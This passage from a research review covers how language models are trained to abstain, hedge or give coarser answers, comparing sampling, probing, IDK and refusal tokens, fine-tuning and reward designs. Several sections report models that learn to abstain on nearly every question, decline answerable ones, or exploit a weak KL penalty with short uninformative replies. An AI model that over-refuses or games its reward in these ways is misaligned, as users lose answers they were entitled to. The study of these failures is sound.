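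With more reasoning, the models solved more problems and R1-32B's confidence in its correct answers rose. More answers therefore passed a high confidence threshold, although their accuracy sometimes fell as answers to harder problems passed too. With an error penalty of 1, answering only when confidence reached 0.95 scored much better than answering every question.

The two studies are compatible. Jurayj and colleagues used only questions with answers, where longer reasoning can turn a guess into a solution, but it can't supply missing information such as the dog's weight. They also used software to abstain, while Kirichenko and colleagues left that to the model. Thirty problems are too few for precise estimates, and all the models in both studies are now old.

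Wang and colleagues found the same mismatch between stated confidence and decisions in DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model. With reasoning turned on, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 74 to 47 percentage points. But at high penalties its decisions followed the threshold rule only 12% of the time, compared with 18% without reasoning.

### Stopping when the reasoning shows doubt

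Xie and colleagues use the doubts a model writes in its reasoning, without reacting to every "Wait". They compared reasoning about solvable school mathematics problems with reasoning about versions that lacked necessary information, and collected 102 phrases typical of reasoning about the incomplete versions, such as "impossible to determine". Software counts these phrases every 250 tokens, stops the model when they become unusually frequent, and can then show the user "I don't know". A conformal method sets the frequency threshold using only solvable problems.

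In tests on 12 reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems, this method stopped 49% to 75% of the attempts at unsolvable problems and wrongly stopped 3% to 6% of the attempts at solvable ones. When told to answer only if confident and otherwise to say "I am not sure", the models abstained on at most 12% of the unsolvable problems.

The researchers also tried stopping the model whenever its reasoning grew unusually long. This wrongly stopped up to 21% of the attempts at solvable problems, so length alone is a poor sign of uncertainty. The phrase method needs access to the reasoning text, can't detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in that text, and misses short reasoning that ends before the first check.

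### When the reasoning runs out of tokens

A token limit can also cut off a model's reasoning when the model has no particular doubt. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) studies models whose reasoning and answer share one limit. With a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 99.0% when the reasoning finished and 31.8% when it was cut off. Harder problems need more reasoning, which probably explains part of this gap. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost none of the cut-off replies contained an answer.

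A higher token limit largely prevents empty replies. In one set of runs in *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), 36% to 50% of replies were empty at a limit of 1,536 tokens, depending on the prompt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192, about 2% to 5% were empty.

Researchers can also mistake an empty reply for caution. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether reasoning stops a model from committing to a wrong answer, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash when they need to bring the car. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help. But 31 of the 35 replies that committed to no answer had run out of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 4,096, the benefit disappeared.

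Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, count unfinished replies separately from wrong ones. They ran ten model configurations on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while stronger ones such as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 more often failed by running out of tokens. A higher limit might therefore help the stronger models more, while the weaker ones have a greater need for a way to abstain.

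Software can also ask a model to answer from its unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) did this with seven reasoning models in September and October 2026. It gave each model its own unfinished reasoning, turned off further thinking, and asked for an answer and a confidence score in at most 48 tokens. The visible reply stays short but includes a number that software can compare with a threshold.

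Forcing a model to stop reasoning can fail if there is no separate limit on the length of its answer. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) describes models that kept reasoning in the visible answer after software cut off their hidden reasoning. In one case the answer ran to 8,192 tokens and was marked wrong, although an adjusted version of the method got the right answer in 24 tokens.

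## How do training examples teach abstention and less precise answers?

Sampling, probing and thresholding all need extra software each time the model answers. Supervised fine-tuning instead adjusts the model's parameters in advance to make example replies such as "I don't know" or "1958" more likely. Choosing which questions should get those replies is hard because it depends on what the particular model can answer accurately, and how precisely.

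### Finding what the model does not know

In an early method called *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the answer key. They counted the questions it got right as known and the rest as unknown. They then rewrote the training replies to reflect this split and fine-tuned the model on them. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to produce an answer even when the question is beyond its knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues think teaches it to guess.

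The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", which teaches the model to hedge. A variant, R-Tuning-R, teaches the model to abstain by replacing the answers to questions the model doesn't know the answer to with phrases such as "It is not known".

After training with R-Tuning-R, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions in a test of simple facts, such as people's citizenship, and got 87.1% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered every question and got 66.5% right. Per hundred questions, abstention avoided about 28 errors and lost about 28 correct answers, so it was worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. A smaller model declined more than 97% of multiple-choice questions on new subjects and got a quarter of the rest right, no better than guessing among four options.

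R-Tuning needs an answer key to sort the questions, but sorting them by the model's own confidence may work almost as well. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They replaced the least confident answers with "I'm not sure" and left the rest unchanged. On six small models, they found no detectable difference in selective risk (the error rate on questions the model chooses to answer) between this method and one that used an answer key, at roughly equal coverage. Llama-3.1-8B had a selective risk of 44.5% before training, 16.4% after training with the confidence labels, and 14.9% with the answer key. However, the confidence method leaves confident errors in the training data, where the model learns to imitate them.

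Examples can also come from questions that nobody could answer. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) built HypoTermInstruct, a set of 31,487 replies to questions about terms that don't exist. They compared 200 training runs that used some of these examples with 200 matched runs that used ordinary ones. The median gain on their own test of invented terms ranged from 1.36% to 26.46%. The median gain on a more general measure of factual accuracy was only about half a percent, so recognizing an invented term seems to be a fairly separate skill from recognizing that one doesn't know a real fact.

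### One token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a single new token, IDK, to the model's vocabulary for abstaining. They taught the model to use it by continuing its pretraining on ordinary text, so they needed no questions or answer key.

In pretraining, the target at each step is normally the token that actually comes next. Cohen and colleagues move a share w of that target to IDK when the model's top choice is wrong:

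w = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the top token)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then w = ½ × (1 − 0.3/0.6) = 0.25, so the target becomes 75% "France" and 25% IDK. If "France" is already the top choice, w is 0, and an extra term penalizes any probability the model gives to IDK. Without these safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

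The table gives results in percent for Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The coverage figures follow from the accuracy figures that Cohen and colleagues report.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Selective risk | Correct, of all questions | PopQA coverage | Selective risk | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 100 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Threshold on token probability | 58 | 29.6 | 41.1 | 32 | 35.4 | 20.6 |
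| Agreement among samples | 77 | 31.5 | 52.5 | 30 | 31.3 | 20.4 |
| IDK token | 72 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 26 | 21.9 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the errors with no net loss of correct answers. On PopQA's more obscure subjects, it removed 15 correct answers and about 59 errors per hundred questions. The method did slightly better than comparing several sampled answers, although it needs only one answer from the model. It failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, whose training became unstable.

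*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for developers to adjust how often a model declines after it has been trained. In the fine-tuning examples, each refusal begins with a "refuse" token and every other reply begins with a "respond" token. When the trained model receives a question, software reads the probability of "refuse" and inserts that token if the probability is above a threshold T. The token then steers the rest of the reply. In the paper's illustration, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model corrects the mistake when T is low and invents a date when T is high.

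Changing T needs no retraining, and testing a new value takes little compute because the model only has to score the first token of its response. In one test with Llama 3 8B, lowering T to 0.1 raised the refusal rate for requests that the model should decline, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Using a separate token for each of five reasons to decline worked better. Lowering T for only two of them raised refusals of questions with no definite answer from 85.6% to 93.6%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could use the same approach to make a model admit ignorance more often without making it refuse more requests on safety grounds.

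T is a threshold on the probability of the "refuse" token, not the confidence threshold from the scoring rule. If that probability matched the chance of a wrong answer, an error penalty of 3 would call for a T of 0.25. But it only reflects which requests were refused in the training examples, and those included unsafe and incomplete requests as well as questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. A developer therefore has to choose T by testing several values on questions with known answers.

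A single token suits a tight length limit because the user never has to see it. Software can turn it into "I don't know", a null value in a form or silence from a voice assistant. If the token comes at the start of a reply, it also remains when the reply is cut off. The text after it does not always match. In one run, the model answered after 29 of 1,048 "refuse" tokens and declined after 46 of 323 "respond" tokens, so the software should act on the token rather than the wording. The IDK token can cause problems in longer text, where it is likely to appear somewhere, so Cohen and colleagues set the software to ignore it when they tested summaries.

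An opening token commits the model before it has written an answer, and in Moon's tests, checking a finished answer seemed to work better. A model with hidden reasoning could avoid this problem by producing the token after its reasoning and before the visible reply.

### Teaching a model to say "1958"

Neither token can preserve the part of an answer that the model does know. Ellinger and Groh address this by training models on less precise answers. Their main training set asks for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people, and they build a separate set of replies for each model:

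1. **Sample.** The model answers each question 20 times.
2. **Find the common value.** Software works out every coarser value that an answer implies. For example, "14 March 1879" implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. It then picks the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support.
3. **Write the reply.** Software rewrites the model's own sentences to state that value. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has enough support, the reply is "I don't know".
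4. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to give the reply directly, from the question alone.

The weakest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, received 3,418 targets, of which 89 were exact dates and 748 were abstentions. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, received 4,339, of which 1,318 were exact dates and 105 were abstentions. A smaller second source of examples tests whether a model can distinguish the correct answer from 20 wrong ones at each level of detail.

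Like DRAG, the rule can't catch an error that the model repeats. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898, so it was trained to answer "1898".

Ellinger and Groh score the results with their measure of informativeness. For a date that narrows the possibilities to a window of w years, the formula is

informativeness = log(1,000 / w) / log(365,000)

where 365,000 is roughly the number of days in a thousand years. A correct answer earns its informativeness, an answer with any error scores −1, and an abstention scores 0. The film director David Lean died on April 16, 1991. Before training, Gemma gave the date as April 20, 1991, which scores −1. After training it said "April 1991". A month is 1/12 of a year, so this scores log(12,000) / log(365,000), or about 0.73.

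The formula also shows a weakness in the 16-out-of-20 rule. If a correct answer scores g and an error scores −1, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 1/(1 + g). This threshold is 65% for a year, which scores 0.54, but 85% for a century, which scores only 0.18. If agreement among samples matched the chance of being right, a century supported by exactly 16 answers would score less on average than "I don't know". Requiring more agreement for vaguer answers would fit the scoring better.

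### What the training achieved

Scores in the table are multiplied by 100. The last column shows the untrained model's score when its answers are cut to the best fixed level of detail, as in the comparison with DRAG.

| Model and question type | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Score before | Score after | Score, best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | 13.8 | 56.0 | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
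| Ministral 3 3B, dates | 38.4 | 69.5 | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 61.0 | 70.1 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | 50.0 | 62.6 | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | 31.1 | 47.6 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | 44.1 | 31.9 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | 40.2 | 65.4 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 59.5 | 61.0 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

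Training raised accuracy on dates by 9 to 42 percentage points. Vaguer answers can easily produce some of that gain, and giving every date at one fixed level of precision led to even higher accuracy with every model. The score is a fairer test than accuracy. On the score, training clearly beat the fixed level for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places. The three smaller models' other leads were too small to be conclusive. For Gemma on dates, cutting every answer to the year scored clearly better than training.

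Ministral's accuracy on places fell, but its score rose because it made fewer errors. Ellinger and Groh also rescored the answers without a penalty for errors. Training then lowered the place scores of all four models, so it helps with places only if errors do harm.

Although the trained models answer only once, the three smaller ones scored higher than DRAG on dates. DRAG scored higher for Ministral on places, and the other comparisons favoring DRAG were inconclusive.

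The choice of training replies seems to matter, not just the extra training. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single answers of its own, rewritten in the same way but not checked for agreement, its accuracy on dates fell slightly. They ran this test only on LFM and trained each of the main models only once.

### Results on new question types

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on kinds of questions that were absent from training, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Before training, LFM answered that Jean Racine wrote the *Henriade*, which is by Voltaire. After training, it correctly answered that a French author wrote it. All four models gave vaguer answers more often when their original confidence was low, on these questions and on two other tests.

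Accuracy on the new kinds of questions rose for every model, but Gemma also abstained much less often. Before training, it got 25.4% of the questions right and 23.7% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Afterwards, it got 36.2% right and 61.0% wrong. With an error penalty of 1 and full credit for vague answers, its score per hundred questions would fall from about 2 to −25. Of the four trained models, only Qwen would score higher than a model that always abstained.

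Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring 80% agreement for every model encouraged answers despite some disagreement. The mix of examples may also have taught Gemma to answer almost every question, since only about 2% of its training targets were abstentions and each counted half as much as any other target.

### Too much abstention

More often, abstention training makes models decline questions they could answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models from Trust-Align, which trains them to abstain when the documents they receive don't contain the answer. The 3-billion-parameter version correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every model without Trust-Align training attempted at least 78.7%.

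The model also chose poorly which questions to skip. The original model had been right on 43.2% of the answerable questions that the trained model declined, not much below its overall 49.1%. The test also accepts answers from memory, which is a little unfair to Trust-Align. Still, a model that skips questions almost at random loses correct answers without becoming much more reliable on the rest.

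How often a model abstains depends partly on the proportion of abstentions in its training data. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), raising that proportion from 10% to 50% increased abstention by nearly 53% and lowered accuracy by 6.2%. Ellinger and Groh adjusted the weight of the abstention examples for LFM. Leaving these examples out gave the highest accuracy on dates, 79%, but a score of 1.4. Half weight gave 64% accuracy and a score of 8.3, while full weight gave 53% and 6.3.

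Training a model to abstain on some questions can also make it abstain on unrelated ones. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events that happened after its training ended. It then also declined about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. They prevented this by adding an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer because they were about events it knew. For a model that answers in a few words, such a pair could be a question about an obscure person's date of birth, which it should decline, and one about a famous person's, which it should answer.

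Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute part of the problem to similar questions with opposite labels. Under a rule like R-Tuning's, if a model gets one capital city right and a similar one wrong, it learns to answer the first question and decline the second, even though its internal representations of the two are nearly the same. Ellinger and Groh avoid some of this conflict by sorting questions by agreement across 20 sampled answers instead of by whether a single answer is right.

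### Labels that go stale

The labels reflect which questions the model could answer before training, but training changes what it can answer. Halfway through, the model may be able to correctly answer a question that was labeled "I don't know" at the start, and further training then teaches it to respond "I don't know" anyway.

Zhu and colleagues measured the change by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions that it already answered well. Among multiple-choice questions on which it had initially done badly, 69% improved. Any rise in the probability of the correct option counted as an improvement, even if the model still got the question wrong. On TriviaQA, where the answers are short and there are no options to choose from, their figures imply that only about 12% improved. For TriviaQA, though, the researchers counted correct answers among ten samples, which can miss small changes. Even so, stale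 labels look like a smaller problem for short factual answers than the 69% suggests.

Their remedy, CRaFT, starts with a trial round of fine-tuning and discards the "unknown" questions on which the model improves. It also keeps only the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

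| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score per 100, λ = 1 | Score per 100, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 66.8 | 33.2 | 33.6 | −32.8 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 33.1 | −8.5 |
| Labels from right and wrong answers | 45.4 | 13.2 | 32.2 | 5.8 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

CRaFT made fewer errors than the simpler labels but also gave fewer correct answers, so it didn't fix excessive abstention here. At a penalty of 1, no method beat always answering, and a plain prompt did about as well as training. Training was clearly worthwhile at a penalty of 3.

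Developers often teach abstention after other training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) warns that this step can make a model lose correct answers it has only just learned, even when its overall accuracy hardly changes. The study detects such losses by comparing the model's answers to each question before and after the abstention step.

### Training with a length limit

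None of these studies trained a model under an explicit length limit. Ellinger and Groh capped the sampled answers at 50 tokens while preparing the examples, and their trained models tended to give shorter replies. But the training questions didn't mention a limit, and nothing in the training penalized long answers. The models probably learned to be brief from the short sentences in their examples.

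A model that learns to abstain without a length limit may not abstain under one, as Moon's test of a request for brevity showed. An obvious next step is to repeat each training question with no limit, with a word limit and with a fixed form to fill in, while keeping the intended answer the same. The model would then be trained to answer "1958" to the question about Mark Bils whether or not the user asked for brevity.

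## How do rewards teach abstention, and what does a length penalty change?

Fine-tuning on examples fixes in advance which questions should get "I don't know", and those labels can become outdated as the model learns. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers the model gives at each stage of training. A grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers don't have to write the ideal reply, but they do have to decide how much reward an abstention should get.

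### Comparing answers in a group

Most recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. It samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

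Suppose a model answers the question about Mark Bils four times, giving three wrong dates and one "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else gives all four replies −1, so the model learns nothing from them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The group's average is then −0.75, so the abstention scores 0.75 above average and each wrong date 0.25 below. The table shows these differences for three groups, before dividing by the standard deviation.

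| Group of four | Right-or-wrong: correct | Wrong | Abstention | Three-way: correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | – | 0 | 0 | – | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

The right-or-wrong reward never scores an abstention above an error. The three-way reward always does, and it puts an abstention above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This is the threshold rule for an error penalty of 1, applied to the model's own samples. The middle row is an exception to Wei and colleagues' description, in which any group with both an abstention and a correct answer discourages abstaining.

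They trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on four sets of factual questions, which it had to answer from memory. The table gives the averages in percent, with a score that deducts one point for each error.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 |
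| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | −26.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |

The three-way reward removed more than 32 errors per hundred questions and lost only one correct answer. The right-or-wrong reward found a few more correct answers but eliminated abstention. Even so, about 40% of the answers from the model trained with the three-way reward were wrong, so at any error penalty above about 1.5 it would have scored higher by never answering. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, it gave twice as many wrong answers as correct ones.

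The trade-off was less severe when the model could read retrieved documents. In that setting, errors on CRAG, one of the four tests, fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

### How much should an abstention earn?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". Answering has an expected reward of 2q − 1, where q is the chance of being right, so it beats abstaining when q > (1 + r)/2. The table gives their results in percent and adds this threshold.

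| r | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The threshold rule predicts part of Granite's switch from never abstaining to always abstaining, even though the switch looks like unstable training. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain at r = −0.5. The rule would also predict a sharp jump between r = −0.25 and r = 0 if Granite's chance of being right on most questions were between 37.5% and 50%, but the study did not measure this.

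With r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, which was close to the best it could do. This earned 30 points per hundred questions, while the more selective behaviour it learned with r = 0 would have earned about 32 if scored with r = 0.3. That difference means little with only about 100 test questions. Qwen still answered well over half the questions when trained with the same reward, so developers can't simply copy a setting that worked for another model.

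*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. Its checker compares the whole reply with retrieved web pages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. On this reward alone, a model should answer only if it is certain.

A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, prevents this by discouraging the model from moving away from its original behaviour. With Qwen3-8B, errors on PopQA fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per hundred questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18. When the prompt required a guess, the model was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the facts. When the KL penalty was too weak, however, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative replies.

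The model also wrote shorter answers, even without a length penalty. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When a single error forfeits the whole reward, every extra claim risks losing it, so a reward for accuracy can itself act as a length penalty.

### Always abstaining and never abstaining

Some models stop answering even when the reward favours answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search Wikipedia before they reply. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. With no reward for abstaining, the agent got 49.3% of the questions right. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of them and got none right, although it could have earned about ten times as much by answering.

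The researchers think this happens because refusing is much easier to learn than searching in several steps. An untrained agent seldom finds the right answer, so it can earn more by taking the small but certain reward for refusing. When they first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 examples of successful searching, the collapse disappeared. The agent then abstained only 44% of the time, even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining.

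Another version of the reward for abstaining depends on the question. It starts at 1 − p^γ, where p is how often an earlier version of the agent got that question right and γ is an adjustable "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ reduces the reward for abstaining, and a correction lowers it further if the agent abstains too often. For the agent that had already learned to search, the best setting led to about 16 fewer errors and about 2 fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

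In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar "abstention trap" in ordinary question answering with the three-way reward. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups favours abstaining. The model can therefore learn to say "I don't know" before it learns to answer better. Once it always abstains, every reply in a group earns the same reward, so learning stops. This happened quickly in their runs with the smallest batches.

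Their remedy treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one sampled answer in its group is correct. In that case, a correct answer earns 1, while errors and abstentions each lose 1. If no sampled answer is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error loses 1. The model's latest answers determine these labels, so they stay current. In an initial stage, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model gets better at answering.

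The table shows results, in percent, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last two columns show scores calculated for two error penalties.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 | −3.4 |
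| Qwen2.5 7B, KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. It beats the three-way reward with both models on the researchers' own reliability measure, which gives less weight to errors, but only with Llama at the lower penalty on the scores used here. This is probably because KARL defines knowledge generously. A model that is right only 20% of the time will get at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight, and KARL penalizes abstaining in all of those groups.

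The opposite failure occurs when a model never tries abstaining, because training can only reinforce replies that appear among the samples. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite open-ended mathematics problems and allowed "I don't know", it abstained on 0.03% of them. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight samples would contain an abstention. After training, the model solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%, but never abstained. KARL had the same problem when its first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, which eliminated abstention. The second stage never restored it.

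Fine-tuning the model to abstain before reinforcement learning solves the exploration problem, but it can do harm. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on medical questions after replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They point out that this halves the untrained model's errors, but compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave only 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 31 fewer correct ones. Random labels show the model how to abstain but not when. A warm-up with labels based on the model's own mistakes did even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong, perhaps because about 60% of the model's replies were already abstentions when reinforcement learning began.

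### One model for each penalty

A model trained with a fixed reward learns a fixed level of caution, so *Honesty over Accuracy* trains a separate model for each error penalty, a method called Reinforced Hesitation. On difficult mathematics problems, a model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained, while one trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

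With a penalty of 10, the puzzle model briefly abstained on 97% of easy puzzles before falling back to about 10%, while it kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. A model that abstains too much early in training can therefore recover, as long as it still answers sometimes and those answers are right.

Software can combine the models by asking the most cautious one first and moving to the next whenever a model abstains. On the mathematics problems, four models in sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. But the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong by itself, so the extra models added little there.

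When a single model was given the penalty in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models.

### Why the target disappears in training

It would be more convenient to have one model follow a confidence target p stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong answer −p/(1 − p) and an abstention 0. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) trained a model this way with randomly chosen targets, but the model's behaviour hardly depended on the target. He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and traced it to the division by the standard deviation.

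Consider a group in which the rewards take only two values, a higher one H and a lower one L. If a fraction ρ of the answers earn H, then

average = ρH + (1 − ρ)L

standard deviation = (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ))

An answer that earns H is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the average, and one that earns L is ρ(H − L) below it. Dividing both by the standard deviation gives

advantage of H = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

advantage of L = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

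The rewards have cancelled out, so the advantages no longer depend on the target p. For example, in a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58, whether the target is 50%, where an error loses 1 point, or 90%, where it loses 9. The push towards abstaining should be nine times as strong in the second case.

Groups with all three outcomes preserve some information about the target, but they were rare in the researchers' runs and became rarer during training. Groups with a single outcome, from which the model learns nothing, became the most common.

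Their method, RLEC, subtracts the average but leaves out the division. This restores the effect of the target and creates a new problem, because the penalty −p/(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. A few questions with high targets can then dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, where b ≥ 0. The expected reward for answering becomes

(1 − p)^(b − 1) × (q − p)

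The first factor is always positive, so answering still beats abstaining exactly when q > p. Setting b = 0 gives the original rewards. With b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p, so no penalty exceeds 1. When the researchers kept b at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. When they kept b at 1, the model barely distinguished the targets. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

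### How well the model follows the target

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight sets of mathematics, factual and science questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, which is about 9 points short of the highest target. The results for ERT and TruthRL hardly changed as the target rose.

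RLEC's results differed greatly between subjects, which the average doesn't show. On school mathematics, it met every target. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it missed its targets by an average of 38 percentage points, although they averaged only 45%. Its score there was below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model did about as badly on this test. Reasoning may help a model judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem works, but it does little to help the model judge whether a half-remembered date is correct.

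On competition mathematics, the larger model responded even to one-percentage-point differences in the target. As the target rose, wrong answers fell much faster than correct ones, so the model tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong.

These results challenge the conclusion in *Honesty over Accuracy* that separate models are the only reliable option. Dividing by the standard deviation may not explain that study's weak result, though, because its puzzle experiments used a version of GRPO that omits this step. If its mathematics experiments did too, a more likely cause is that the largest penalties dominated training.

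*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested several changes to reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, which gave brief factual answers or "IDK", and none produced consistent gains. Its reward is the same as RLEC's with b = 1, the setting that failed for He and colleagues, and it trained on only 504 questions. Either the reward or the small training set could explain the result.

In the same study, leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to judge its answers worked better. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with the original model's calibrated confidence. On Natural Questions, the selector still scored worse than always abstaining. It adds nothing to the visible answer, so it works with any length limit.

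### Rewarding a stated confidence

A model can also learn to attach a number to every answer, which leaves the decision about showing it to software. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to do this with a method called RLCR. If c is the stated confidence, the rewards are

correct answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

A correct answer stated with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. Stating the true chance of being right, q, maximizes the expected reward, which is then q². Because q² rises with q, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

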